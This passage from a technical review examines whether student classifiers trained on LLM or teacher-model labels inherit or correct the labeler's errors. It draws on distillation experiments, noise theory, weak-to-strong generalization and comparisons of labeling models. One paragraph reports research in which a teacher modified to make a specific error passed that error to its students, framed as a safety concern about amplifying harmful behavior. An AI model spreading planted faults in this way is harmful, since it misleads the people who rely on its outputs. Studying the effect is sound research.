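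Agarwal and colleagues set every tagger's threshold so that it found half of the top-quark jets (a recall of 0.50), then compared the false positives, which are the ordinary jets that a tagger accepted. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false positives than the same student did when trained alone.

The next table gives the counts for one student, a small Transformer, with a weak, a stronger and a very strong teacher. The shares in the last column are calculated from the counts.

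| Teacher | Training of the student | False positives shared with this teacher | Other false positives | Share that is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParT | Alone | 329 | 185 | 64% |
| ParT | Distilled | 372 | 87 | 81% |
| L-GATr-slim | Alone | 261 | 253 | 51% |
| L-GATr-slim | Distilled | 283 | 88 | 76% |
| ParT, pretrained | Alone | 211 | 303 | 41% |
| ParT, pretrained | Distilled | 235 | 100 | 70% |

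Most of the overlap between the teacher's and student's false positives existed without distillation. The pretrained version of ParT wrongly accepted about 310 ordinary jets in the test set. The student trained without a teacher accepted about two thirds of the same jets, and distillation raised this to about three quarters. Across all 30 teacher-student pairs, distillation added between 6 and 67 shared false positives.

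The increase is small, but another comparison shows that it comes from students taking on some errors particular to their own teacher. Agarwal and colleagues looked at ordinary jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. Students of the teacher that accepted a jet were more likely to accept it than students of the teacher that rejected it. Since the jet is the same in both cases, its difficulty cannot explain the difference.

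Missed positives show a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the top-quark jets into ten groups by the pretrained teacher's confidence. In the least confident group, the teacher mistook about half of the jets for ordinary ones. The student did better than the teacher on this group when trained alone, but distillation made its mistakes more like the teacher's.

The last column of the jet table gives the share of the student's errors that its teacher also made, which is the same kind of measure as the overlap for named entities. With the weak teacher, this share is 81%, as high as for wrong entity boundaries, but it is still 64% for a student trained without a teacher. A similar part of the 79% overlap for missed entities might therefore remain in a student trained on human labels.

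The share of the student's errors that its labeler also made can rise even when the student copies very little. With the pretrained teacher, it rose from 41% to 70%, mainly because 203 of the student's other errors disappeared. The student repeated only 24 more of the teacher's errors. A drop in other errors cannot explain the entity results in the same way, because LLM labels led to more errors there than human labels did. Still, counting how many of the labeler's errors the student repeats, with and without the labeler's labels, is a better way to measure copying.

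The jet students probably repeated a smaller share of their teacher's mistakes than a student trained only on hard LLM labels would, because they also learned from the true labels. Their training objective gave the true labels a weight of 0.3 and the teacher's soft labels a weight of 0.7, so on many jets the true label counteracted the teacher's mistake.

### Copied errors and total errors

Copying some of a teacher's mistakes did not make the jet students worse overall. In each of the 30 pairs, distillation removed more false positives than it added. It removed 74 to 203 on jets the teacher classified correctly and added 6 to 67 on jets the teacher got wrong.

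Mason-Williams and colleagues reach a more worrying conclusion from a larger set of experiments, in which they trained more than 4,000 models on images, sounds and text. They compared each student with the better of two controls. One started from the same weights as the teacher but saw the training data in a different order. The other learned from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability.

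In many settings the student was barely more similar to its teacher than the controls were. Where the similarity was clearly greater, agreement usually increased more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers. Among the text experiments, this difference was largest for a small language model that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. Its agreement with the teacher exceeded that of the controls by up to 10 percentage points on the teacher's errors and just over 2 points on its correct predictions. A student half as wide as its teacher showed the same imbalance. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety concern because distillation could amplify harmful behavior. When they modified a teacher to make a specific error, its students copied the error.

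The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the percentages are calculated separately for the teacher's errors and its correct answers, and the errors are far fewer. The pretrained teacher misclassified only about 310 of the roughly 200,000 ordinary jets in the test set. The 24 added errors raise the student's agreement with the teacher's errors by 8 percentage points, while the 203 removed errors raise its agreement with the teacher's correct answers by only 0.1 points. By the measure of Mason-Williams and colleagues, this is a strong preference for the teacher's mistakes, yet the student's false positives fell from 514 to 335. Their Shakespeare students were also slightly more accurate than the control trained without a teacher, at 58.1% compared with 57.4%.

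Part of the imbalance is probably arithmetic, because accurate models already agree on most of their correct answers and that agreement can't rise much further.

An experiment with photographs suggests that students are likely to copy more of a teacher's errors when the teacher makes more mistakes on its training data. The first teacher had fitted its training images almost perfectly, with 99.98% accuracy, and students copied hardly any of its errors (the excess on errors was about 0.2 percentage points). Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained a new teacher on randomly distorted images. Its training accuracy was only 84%, though it did better on new images, and the excess rose to about 12 points. A teacher that reproduces the true labels on its training images gives a student few mistakes to learn. An LLM labeler is more like the second teacher, because nobody has fitted it to the correct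 labels of the texts it is given.

LLM labels often replace human labels, whereas the jet teachers' outputs supplemented the true labels. This is why distillation could remove errors from the jet students, while XLM-RoBERTa made more errors with LLM labels than with human ones. A project that can afford good human labels for all its training texts would lose accuracy to inherited errors if it used LLM labels instead, but if it can afford only a few human labels, a student trained on LLM labels may still be more accurate than one trained on those few.

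### Labels that the student has memorized

A student can also repeat a labeler's mistake because it has memorized that label. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) trained students to name a child of a given person. LLMs often fail at this kind of question even when they can name the child's parent. For each question, several LLMs scored a list of candidate names, and the name with the highest score became the label. The scoring methods that Seo and Lim compared produced correct labels for between 54% and 92% of the 1,390 questions in their main set.

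Students with 0.6 billion parameters then learned the labels. They reproduced their assigned label exactly for about 80% to 90% of the questions. Their answers sometimes contained misspelled or incomplete names, so a program replaced each answer with the most similar name on a fixed list. This raised the share of matching answers to more than 97%, however accurate the labels were.

The students had seen all of these questions in training, with each label appearing about 25 times based on the published settings. The 97% rate therefore shows that they memorized their labels, but it isn't evidence that they carried errors over to new questions.

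The students memorized wrong labels as readily as right ones. In the least accurate set, 645 questions had wrong labels, and the student answered only 3 to 5 of them correctly in each of three training runs. Seo and Lim also compared two sets of labels on the 666 questions where the sets disagreed. One set was right on only 5% of these questions, but students trained on it returned its label 97% of the time. The questions were the same for both sets, so the labels must have made the difference, as with the jets that two teachers labeled differently.

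The students had little chance of correcting a wrong label because, apart from a shared surname, a person's name gives no clue to their children's names. In separate tests, students that never received labels for questions about a person's children named a true child less than 3% of the time. The words of a complaint, by contrast, are evidence about the right answer, and a student can learn from other complaints with similar wording.

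Still, memorization can distort a test of whether a text classifier inherits its labeler's errors. If the test includes the student's training texts, the student may repeat the labeler's mistakes because it remembers them, and the overlap in their errors will look larger than it would on new texts. The entity and jet studies avoided this by testing on items that were not in the training set. Memorization can also affect a finished dataset, because when a developer runs a student over a whole collection, including the sample that the LLM labeled, the LLM's errors may survive more often in that sample than in the rest.

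## Why does a student copy some labeling errors and correct others?

A labeler that gets one complaint wrong has usually labeled similar complaints correctly, and the student trains on all of them. Unless it memorizes each label, the student tends to give a new complaint the label that most similar ones had. It therefore tends to correct the labeler's occasional errors, but if the labeler makes the same error on most texts of one kind, the student learns to make it on all of them.

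### Random errors move the threshold

Let h(x) be the probability that a text x is truly positive, given the features the student can use. It is close to 1 for a clear complaint and close to 0 for a thank-you note. For a vague message it may be 0.4, meaning that 40 out of 100 such messages are complaints. Let a be the labeler's miss rate (1 minus its recall) and b its false positive rate. If the labeler's errors are random, a and b do not vary from text to text.

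Among texts with the same h(x), the labeler flags a share 1 − a of the positives and a share b of the negatives. The share that it labels positive is therefore

(1 − a)·h(x) + b·(1 − h(x)) = b + (1 − a − b)·h(x)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general version of this formula. A student with enough training data learns this share as its score. If it flags texts that score above 0.5, it flags those where

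h(x) > (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b)

With perfect labels, a and b are both 0 and the threshold is 0.5. A liberal labeler with a = 0.05 and b = 0.25 misses few complaints but flags a quarter of other messages, and its student's threshold falls to 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.36. A conservative labeler with a = 0.40 and b = 0.02 raises its student's threshold to 0.48 / 0.58 = 0.83. The table shows the scores the two students learn.

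| True probability of a complaint | Score learned from the liberal labeler | Score learned from the conservative labeler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The liberal labeler's student scores a vague message at 0.53 and flags it, although the message has only a 40% chance of being a complaint. The conservative labeler's student scores another message at 0.43 and does not flag it, although that message has a 70% chance of being a complaint. A labeler's balance of precision and recall can pass to its student in this way even if the student correctly ranks texts by how likely they are to be complaints.

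Both students still get the unambiguous texts right. A clear positive scores 1 − a and a clear negative scores b, so this holds whenever both error rates are below one half. The student can then be far better than its labeler. Among 10,000 messages that include 1,000 complaints, the liberal labeler would flag 950 complaints and 2,250 other messages, a precision of 0.30. If every message were clear, a student trained on enough of these labels would flag all 1,000 complaints and nothing else.

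The number of similar texts the student sees affects whether it has enough correct labels to outweigh random errors. Suppose the student gives each clear negative the most common label among similar training texts, and the labeler wrongly flagged a quarter of those texts at random. The wrong label would be in the majority about 10% of the time with 5 similar texts and about 0.3% of the time with 25.

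As long as a + b is below 1, random errors also leave the student's ranking of the texts the same as it would be with perfect labels, because a higher h(x) always means a higher score. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this result to astronomy, notes that the only remaining difficulty is finding the right threshold. That threshold is the score of a text with h(x) = 0.5, which is (1 + b − a) / 2, or 0.60 for the liberal labeler's student and 0.31 for the other. A few hundred gold labels can be enough to find it, even if a and b are unknown. This may be why tuning the threshold worked for the homelessness classifiers.

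### Error rates that vary between texts

Real labelers make more errors on some texts than on others. Menon and colleagues let the error rate vary from text to text, provided that it stays below one half and does not depend on the text's true label. The best possible classifier at a threshold of 0.5 is then the same as it would be with correct labels. For example, a labeler that errs on 10% of plain messages and 40% of sarcastic ones, regardless of their true labels, would not change that classifier.

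Labeling errors do make learning harder. A student's shortfall is how much its error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Menon and colleagues prove that the shortfall on the true labels is at most 1 / (1 − 2r) times the shortfall on the labeler's labels, where r is the labeler's highest error rate on any text. This factor is 2 when r is 0.25, 5 when it is 0.40 and 10 when it is 0.45.

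The guarantee applies to accuracy but not to F1 or other measures whose best threshold differs from 0.5. Suppose a company wants to flag every message with at least a 30% chance of being a complaint. A message with exactly a 30% chance scores 0.38 if the labeler errs on 20% of similar texts, and 0.46 if it errs on 40%. No single threshold is right for both, so tuning the threshold can only partly repair a student whose labeler errs much more often on some kinds of text than on others.

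### Repeated errors become rules

An LLM at fixed settings labels a given text nearly the same way every time, so its error rate on any single text is close to 0 or 1. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for this reason, the usual models of random noise do not fit labels from another model. The formula for random errors is still useful because a student generalizes over groups of texts, so what matters is how often the labeler errs among texts the student treats as similar. An error with a definite cause, such as an unusual phrase, can still be unpredictable for a student that does not detect the phrase.

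If the 765 false positives among the customer messages are spread evenly, the labeler's error rate is 8.5% on every kind of message, and a student with enough data flags none of the clear negatives. If the same 765 all fall on a group of 900 refund questions, the error rate there is 85%, so the student flags all 900 and makes more false positives than the labeler did.

When the labeler mislabels most texts of one kind, more training data makes the student more likely to copy the error. With 5 similar refund questions in the training set, the wrong label has the majority 97% of the time, and with 25 it almost always does. As the data grows, the student's error rate on each group of texts it can distinguish from the others moves toward 0 if the labeler's error rate on that group is below one half, and toward 1 if it is above. This may be why the student's excess of positive labels in the social-science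 tasks was larger than GPT-4's in some categories and smaller in others.

With more than two classes, the correct label doesn't need a majority. It only has to be more common than any other single label. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, prove a condition of this type for students trained on an LLM's top-1 labels, meaning its single best answer for each text. Let R(c, d) be the share of texts of class c that carry the label d, and let R(c) be the share of class c with any wrong label. The student gets every training text right if, for each class c and each wrong label d,

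R(c, d) + R(c) < 1 − m

The margin m is smaller when texts of the same class are more similar and when training penalizes large weights more strongly. Without the margin, the condition is that the correct label, which has a share of 1 − R(c), is more common than d.

For example, suppose 45% of complaints are labeled correctly, 30% are labeled "question" and 25% are labeled "praise". The sum is 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85, so with a small margin the student can learn the right class even though most of the labels are wrong. If 40% are labeled correctly and 45% are labeled "question", the sum is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, and the student learns to call complaints questions.

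Xia and colleagues treat the LLM as a classifier that itself learned from noisy labels, and they find that it must meet the same condition as the student to be right. In their theory, a student trained on the LLM's top answer alone therefore tolerates no more noise than its labeler. Training on the LLM's top two answers removes the margin. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed text representations, and errors that depend only on a text's class, so it doesn't cover a labeler that fails on one recognizable part of a class.

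A student can learn the right answer from soft labels even when the teacher's top guess is usually wrong. In *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained teacher image classifiers to be right less than 30% of the time, and the students still reached 90% accuracy on a ten-class set of small photographs. According to their theory, this can work if the true class is usually among the teacher's top few guesses and no wrong class appears there with it too often. Hard labels would have given the students much less information because they keep only the top guess.

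### The part of the error that more labels cannot remove

Lu and Smith express the limit on the student as a sum of two errors. Let P be the true probabilities of the classes for each text, P_S the probabilities with which the labeler assigns them, and Q the probabilities that the student learns. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Averaged over possible training sets,

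student's error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + average of KL(P_S ‖ Q)

The first term is the distance from the truth to the labeler. It doesn't depend on the student, so adding labels can't reduce it. The second term is the estimation error from learning the labeler's behavior from a limited sample, and it shrinks with more labels. Lu and Smith use this split to explain why students trained on LLM labels stop improving earlier than students trained on human labels.

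They also suggest that the first term makes the second worse, because small changes in the training sample do more harm where the labeler is far from the truth. This would explain why their students' predictions varied so much between training runs, but they acknowledge having no rigorous analysis of the effect.

The decomposition measures errors in probabilities, not wrong classifications. On a clear negative, the liberal labeler's false alarm rate of 0.25 gives a divergence of 0.29 from the truth, which more data does not remove. The student still classifies the text correctly, because its score of 0.25 is below 0.5. The first term can therefore be large for a labeler whose student is nearly perfect. If a labeler always gives the same wrong answer to a text, the divergence is infinite, so with hard labels the formula is more useful for explanation than for calculation.

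### An LLM's errors compared with random ones

*LlamBERT* (Csanády, Muzsai and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM's labeling errors with random ones. The researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 label 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative, and 4.61% of its labels differed from the gold labels. They also flipped random subsets of the gold labels, varying the number flipped. RoBERTa was robust to random flips in its training labels, but Llama 2's errors lowered RoBERTa's accuracy more than an equal number of random errors did.

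This would be expected if many of Llama's errors fall on recognizable kinds of review, since random flips at about 5% are far too rare to outnumber the correct labels. The effect of adding data also fits this explanation. RoBERTa-large reached 96.54% accuracy with gold labels and 94.83% with Llama's labels. Another 50,000 reviews labeled by Llama tripled the training set but raised accuracy only to 94.98%.

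Some of Llama's supposed errors may be faults in the gold labels. Csanády and colleagues had people re-read 100 test reviews on which the student trained on Llama's labels disagreed with the gold label. The readers agreed with the student on 45 reviews and with the gold label on 33, and found the other 22 mixed or neutral. If a labeler consistently draws the line between two classes differently from the gold labels, the student learns the labeler's line, whichever is better.

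The errors of a newer model, Llama-3-70b, also followed a pattern. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compares its labels with artificial noise in which every wrong class is equally likely. The overall error rates were similar, but Llama's accuracy varied more from class to class, and it tended to confuse related classes. A student is more likely to learn these errors than the artificial ones because they concentrate on particular pairs of similar classes.

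### Errors that the student cannot easily fit

Whether a student can copy an error also depends on how the student represents text. Lang and colleagues give the example of a labeler that marks a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only adds up a weight for each word can reproduce these rules exactly, including their mistakes. A simple classifier built on the output of SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, did better than the rules that supplied its labels. In that representation, a review that uses "incredible" sarcastically can be close to correctly labeled negative reviews.

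Lang and colleagues turn this into a condition called expansion. They divide the texts of one class into good ones, which the labeler got right, and bad ones, which it got wrong. Each text has neighbors, such as its paraphrases. Expansion holds if every large enough set of bad texts has many good neighbors. Specifically, if such a set makes up a share s of the bad texts, its neighbors must make up more than a share c·s of the good ones, for some fixed number c.

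Suppose the student gives most texts the same label as most of their neighbors. If it copies the labeler's mistakes on a set of texts, it will also mislabel many of their correctly labeled neighbors, and so disagree with those neighbors' training labels. Correcting the mistakes can therefore fit the training labels better overall than copying them. This argument requires the labeler to be right on more than half of each class. It fails for the refund questions, because their closest neighbors are other refund questions with the same wrong label.

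Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for students that are linear, such as a regression fitted to a fixed representation of the text. They measure mistakes by squared error and split the labeler's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't:

labeler's error = representable part + other part

student's error = representable part + A

The student inherits all of the labeler's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It therefore beats its labeler exactly when the part it filters out is larger than A, the error it would make even with perfect labels. In one of the paper's examples, the labelers have an average error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A developer therefore can't predict how good a student will be from its labeler's accuracy alone.

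Unlabeled texts, however many there are, also can't show whether a student has lower error than its labeler. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same texts, labelers' answers and resulting students, but different correct labels. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its labeler's in one situation and 3 lower in the other, and only correct labels can distinguish the two. The theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a model like BERT, and all the experiments use artificial data, so it remains unknown how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

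### Students that beat their labelers

In *LLMAAA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give the most optimistic account of how a student corrects its labeler. They trained BERT students to extract names and the relations between people, and they assume that each label is correct with some probability p above 0.5, regardless of the text. A sufficiently flexible student then learns to give the correct answer a score of p on every text, so it is always right because p is above 0.5. This is the random case again, with only clear texts and with a and b both equal to 1 − p.

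The argument implies that any labeler slightly better than chance would produce a perfect student, which is too strong a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues call it a toy case, and their own students had F1 scores between 74 and 83 out of 100. They acknowledge that an LLM can be fully deterministic, but reply that its errors are still statistically random across a collection of texts. That is true only if nothing in a text predicts the error, and something in the refund questions does predict it.

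Students trained on labels from GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each had a higher F1 than their labeler on a Chinese dataset of named entities. F1 rose from 29.5 for GPT-3 to 56.6 for its student, from 70.7 to 74.0 for ChatGPT, and from 73.7 to 74.9 for GPT-4. The gain shrank as the labelers improved. GPT-4's student had higher precision than GPT-4 (73.5 compared with 68.7) but lower recall (76.4 compared with 79.4).

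Much of this gain probably came from how the researchers chose and weighted the training texts. Their method repeatedly picks the texts for which the current student's predictions have the lowest confidence, and it uses 100 human-labeled texts to set the weight of each LLM label. When they picked texts at random instead, the average F1 over three datasets was 75.3 for both ChatGPT and its student. A student trained only on the 100 human-labeled texts reached 75.1.

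*Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found better evidence of correction with ordinary training. GPT-3.5 parsed sentences by marking the groups of words that belong together, and T5, a model with 220 million parameters, learned from the results. The student had a higher F1 than GPT-3.5 on both news sentences (71.6 vs. 69.1) and biomedical sentences (63.8 vs. 60.0). It also beat GPT-3.5 by 4.9 and 1.4 points on two tasks that involved extracting details from short requests.

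The student had fitted nearly all its training labels, good and bad. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed 100 sentences that GPT-3.5 had parsed almost perfectly and 100 that it had parsed very badly from the training data, then trained a new student on the rest. The new student agreed closely with GPT-3.5 on the well-parsed sentences but very little on the badly parsed ones. This suggests that the good labels followed a general pattern that the student could learn from other sentences, while the bad ones did not, so the first student could only have memorized them.

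Zhao and colleagues also split new sentences into the half that GPT-3.5 parsed best and the half that it parsed worst. With enough training data, the student nearly matched GPT-3.5 on the better half and beat it on the worse half. The near match is stronger evidence that the student parses well, because almost any other model would look good next to GPT-3.5 on the sentences that GPT-3.5 parsed worst.

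Their multistage method uses this difference between learning and memorizing. It divides the texts into two halves, trains one student on each, and has each student label the half it has not seen. A student that relabeled its own training texts would mostly repeat the labels it had memorized. New students then learn from the new labels. After three stages, F1 rose from 71.6 to 74.2 on news and from 63.8 to 67.5 on biomedical sentences.

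Later results are more modest. Xia and colleagues found that a student trained on single labels was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on the training texts of all six text classification tasks, by 0.2 to 5 percentage points. This is slightly better than would be expected from their theorem, but most of the errors remained. When sorting new questions into six types, GPT-3.5 with a few examples in its prompt got 22.8% wrong and the student got 19.0% wrong, while a small model trained on human labels got only 2.2% wrong. In the study of named entities by Merdjanovska and colleagues, the student beat the newer labelers on only one of four datasets.

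### Clean labels come first in training

A student may correct labeling errors early in training but lose some of that advantage later. In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, Zhao (2023) tracked students as they trained on parsing labels from Codex, an OpenAI code model. The students fitted the more accurate labels first. Partway through training, their answers for some sentences were better than the labels they had not yet learned. Keeping only the labels that the student had fitted best raised its F1 from 77.2 to 78.1 on news sentences and from 65.6 to 68.2 on biomedical ones.

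*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a similar effect for a small neural network that learns from the labels of a simpler, linear one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects labeling errors early in training, but further training can undo part of the gain. When data are scarce, a student that fits all its labels can do well or fail on new examples, depending on how much data it has.

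Long training doesn't always do harm. In the multistage study, the student's performance on new sentences kept improving as it came to match almost all of GPT-3.5's labels. Agreement with the labeler rises whether longer training helps or harms, so a developer needs some gold labels to decide when to stop. Stopping early also can't help with an error that is easier to learn than the correct rule. For example, a student would probably learn to flag any message that mentions a refund before it learned to recognize an actual complaint, because the refund rule is very simple.

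### Weak-to-strong training

Most recent theory on students that surpass their labelers concerns weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from a less capable one. Training BERT on GPT-4's labels is the reverse, since the labeler is much larger than the student. But both cases raise the question of which labeler errors the student can avoid.

In theory, a student's gain over its labeler can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the labeler. Under favorable conditions, the student's error is proportional to the square of the labeler's, so halving the labeler's error would cut the student's to a quarter. With other stopping times or more complicated targets, the gain shrinks or disappears.

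*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) uses a model based on linear regression to separate the errors a student inherits from those it suppresses. On the main patterns the student learns, it copies the labeler's error directly. On the many weaker patterns it does not learn, it strongly dampens the labeler's error, which is mostly noise. But if the labeler lacks a relevant concept altogether, this limits how well the student can perform, because matching the labels requires it to ignore information it could have used.

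In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the difference between the student's and the labeler's errors to their misfit, which is how far the student's predictions are from the labeler's. They find that the student is more likely to improve on the labeler when it comes close to the labeler's posterior mean, roughly the average of the predictions that different trained versions of the labeler would make. Averaging removes the quirks of any one version but would keep mistakes that all versions share.

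The mistakes a student shares with its labeler often come from a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a class that holds for most examples but is not a real reason for the label. For example, most messages that contain the word "refund" might be complaints, while a minority are polite questions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines labelers that learned from data with such a link. The student's result depends on the minority's share both in the labeler's training data and in the texts that the labeler labels for the student.

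These theories best explain how a student can avoid errors caused by a labeler's limited data or size. But when an LLM applies a wrong definition of a category, its errors are consistent, and a student can learn that definition as easily as the right one.

### New texts instead of new labels

Some of the largest reported gains over an LLM come from students that were never trained on its labels for real texts. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3 70B write new examples for each class in 11 languages. They trained XLM-RoBERTa and three small LLMs on these examples and compared these students with Llama-3 as a classifier. The models had to recognize the sentiment or topic of a text, the intent of a request and, in English only, sarcasm.

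When trained on all the generated examples, XLM-RoBERTa was on average 13 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3 in low-resource languages, such as Welsh and Telugu, and 5 to 6 points more accurate in English and German. The result depended heavily on the task. For intent, the small models gained up to 40 points in the low-resource languages, but for sentiment, XLM-RoBERTa never beat Llama-3 and was 5 points worse in English and German.

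Gains from training on LLM-generated examples are not corrections of labeling errors, because the LLM starts from the class and can write a clear case of it. To label a real text, it has to work out the class of something another person wrote, and it may fail on texts near the boundary between classes. An LLM that mistakes refund questions for complaints may still write good complaints. The errors in generated data are texts that don't fit their class or that differ from those the student will later classify.

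The comparison also favors the students. Pecher and colleagues put ten real, human-labeled examples in the prompt when Llama-3 generated texts, but none when it classified them. Part of the students' advantage may come from those examples. A fairer test would have given them to the classifier too.

Generated texts also stopped helping sooner than real ones. XLM-RoBERTa did equally well with generated and human-labeled data up to about 100 examples. With 400 examples, it scored up to 10 points higher with human-labeled data in languages with few or moderate resources, and up to 5 points higher in English and German. Pecher and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the generated texts, and note that they took no special steps to increase variety.

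Lu and Smith argue that when a developer has plenty of real texts, it is better in theory to have an LLM label them than to have it write new ones. Texts written by the LLM add a second source of error because they may not resemble real ones. The results of Zhang and colleagues support this for information extraction from real text. Students trained on 5,000 texts written by ChatGPT averaged an F1 of 68.8, or 74.7 if ChatGPT had seen real examples first. Students trained on only 500 real texts labeled by ChatGPT averaged 75.3 when the researchers chose the texts at random and 79.2 when they chose those the student was least confident about. For family relations, ChatGPT had written simple sentences such as "Mary's father is Adam", which are not much like the news articles in the test.

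## How much does it matter which LLM supplies the labels?

An ideal experiment would have several LLMs label the same texts with the same prompt, train the same student model on each set of labels, and score each student against gold labels. It would repeat each training run several times, since results vary from run to run, and report precision and recall as well as F1. The closest published comparisons each miss at least one of these conditions. They also describe the students by accuracy, F1 or a correlation, so most of the evidence on precision and recall comes from the labels themselves.

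### How labelers differ before any training

Universal NER is a public collection of texts in 22 languages in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organizations. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs the human annotators' guidelines and asked them to mark the same texts. They deliberately did not tune the prompt.

Two of the three LLMs, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, generally marked 30% to 90% more entities than people did on sentences that exist in parallel translations. In the English version, people marked 682 entities and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. Even if GPT-5 Mini found all 682, its precision was at most 0.54 and its F1 at most 0.70. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed most with the human annotators, but its average F1 was only 0.497, compared with 0.741 between human annotators.

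Whether an LLM marked too many or too few entities depended on the language as well as the model. On Hebrew and Korean texts, all three LLMs marked 30% to 60% fewer entities than people did. A student trained on GPT-5 Mini's labels in several languages might therefore over-mark names in English and miss them in Korean. These results can't be used to rank the model families, because Claude Sonnet 4 is a mid-range model while the other two are small and cheap. All three date from 2025, and newer models may make different errors.

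*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 open LLMs on a different task, scoring the educational value of web pages from 0 to 5. Three people scored each of 511 English pages, which were then translated into 35 languages. All 12 LLMs received the same English prompt. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each LLM's scores and the human scores, averaged over the languages; a correlation of 1 means the two rank the pages identically.

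| LLM | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.699 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.684 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.682 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.680 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.645 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.640 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.588 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.462 |

The smallest model did much worse than the rest, but among the others, size was a poor predictor of performance. Gemma 2 did better with 9 billion parameters than with 27 billion, and Qwen2.5 did better with 32 billion than with 72 billion. Model family was a somewhat better predictor, since all four Qwen models scored below the best Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. The differences among the better models are small, though, and may not hold for another task.

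Ali and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B ranked the pages best but did relatively poorly on exact scores. A labeler can put pages in the right order and still score them too high or too low. In that case, changing the student's threshold may help more than changing the labeler.

### Students that select web pages

The FineWeb-Edu collection began with about 460,000 web pages that Llama 3 70B had scored for educational value. A student trained on those scores then selected pages for the whole collection. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) had Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B score the same pages on the same scale, then trained one student on each set of scores. Both students were linear regressions on the output of the same frozen embedding model, so the labels were the only planned difference between them. This comparison meets most of the conditions of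 the ideal experiment, but it had no gold labels to show which student was right.

Su and colleagues ran the two new students and the original FineWeb-Edu classifier on 13 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then tested each classifier by training a language model with 8 billion parameters, whose web training data came from the pages that the classifier had rated highly. The table gives each model's average on nine tests of reasoning and common sense, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

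| Labeler | Share of text selected | Average of nine tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 59.0 | 55.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 9% | 58.1 | 53.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 14% | 58.0 | 54.9 |

The student trained on Nemotron's scores selected about 50% more text than the one trained on Mixtral's. Even if it selected everything that Mixtral's student did, roughly a third of its selection must have been text that Mixtral's student rejected. That share may be larger, because Su and colleagues don't report how much the two selections overlap.

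The language models trained on these selections had nearly the same average score, but only because two large differences cancelled out. On questions about everyday knowledge, the model trained on the Nemotron student's selection scored 54.0 and the one trained on the Mixtral student's scored 46.9. On Social IQA, which asks about social situations, they scored 34.3 and 46.2. The 34.3 is close to what random guessing would score on a three-choice test and may have little to do with the labels, because a model trained on a completely different selection scored 33.9. Without Social IQA, the averages would be 61.0 for Nemotron and 59.6 for Mixtral. Su and colleagues report only one result per selection, so this difference may also be due to chance.

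Benchmark scores like these don't detect labeling errors well. Su and colleagues also compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with one from another project, DCLM, which was trained on examples of instructions and popular Reddit explanations instead of LLM scores. Of the pages in one snapshot that at least one classifier rated highly, both rated only 10.1% highly. Yet the language models trained on their selections had average scores of 59.0 and 58.4. Similar averages therefore don't show that two labelers produce similar students.

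For the final dataset, Su and colleagues replaced each student classifier's raw scores with ranks. They sorted the pages by score into 20 groups of equal size, then used the group numbers to combine the classifiers. This removes any difference in how high the labelers' scores ran overall and leaves only differences in how the students rank the pages.

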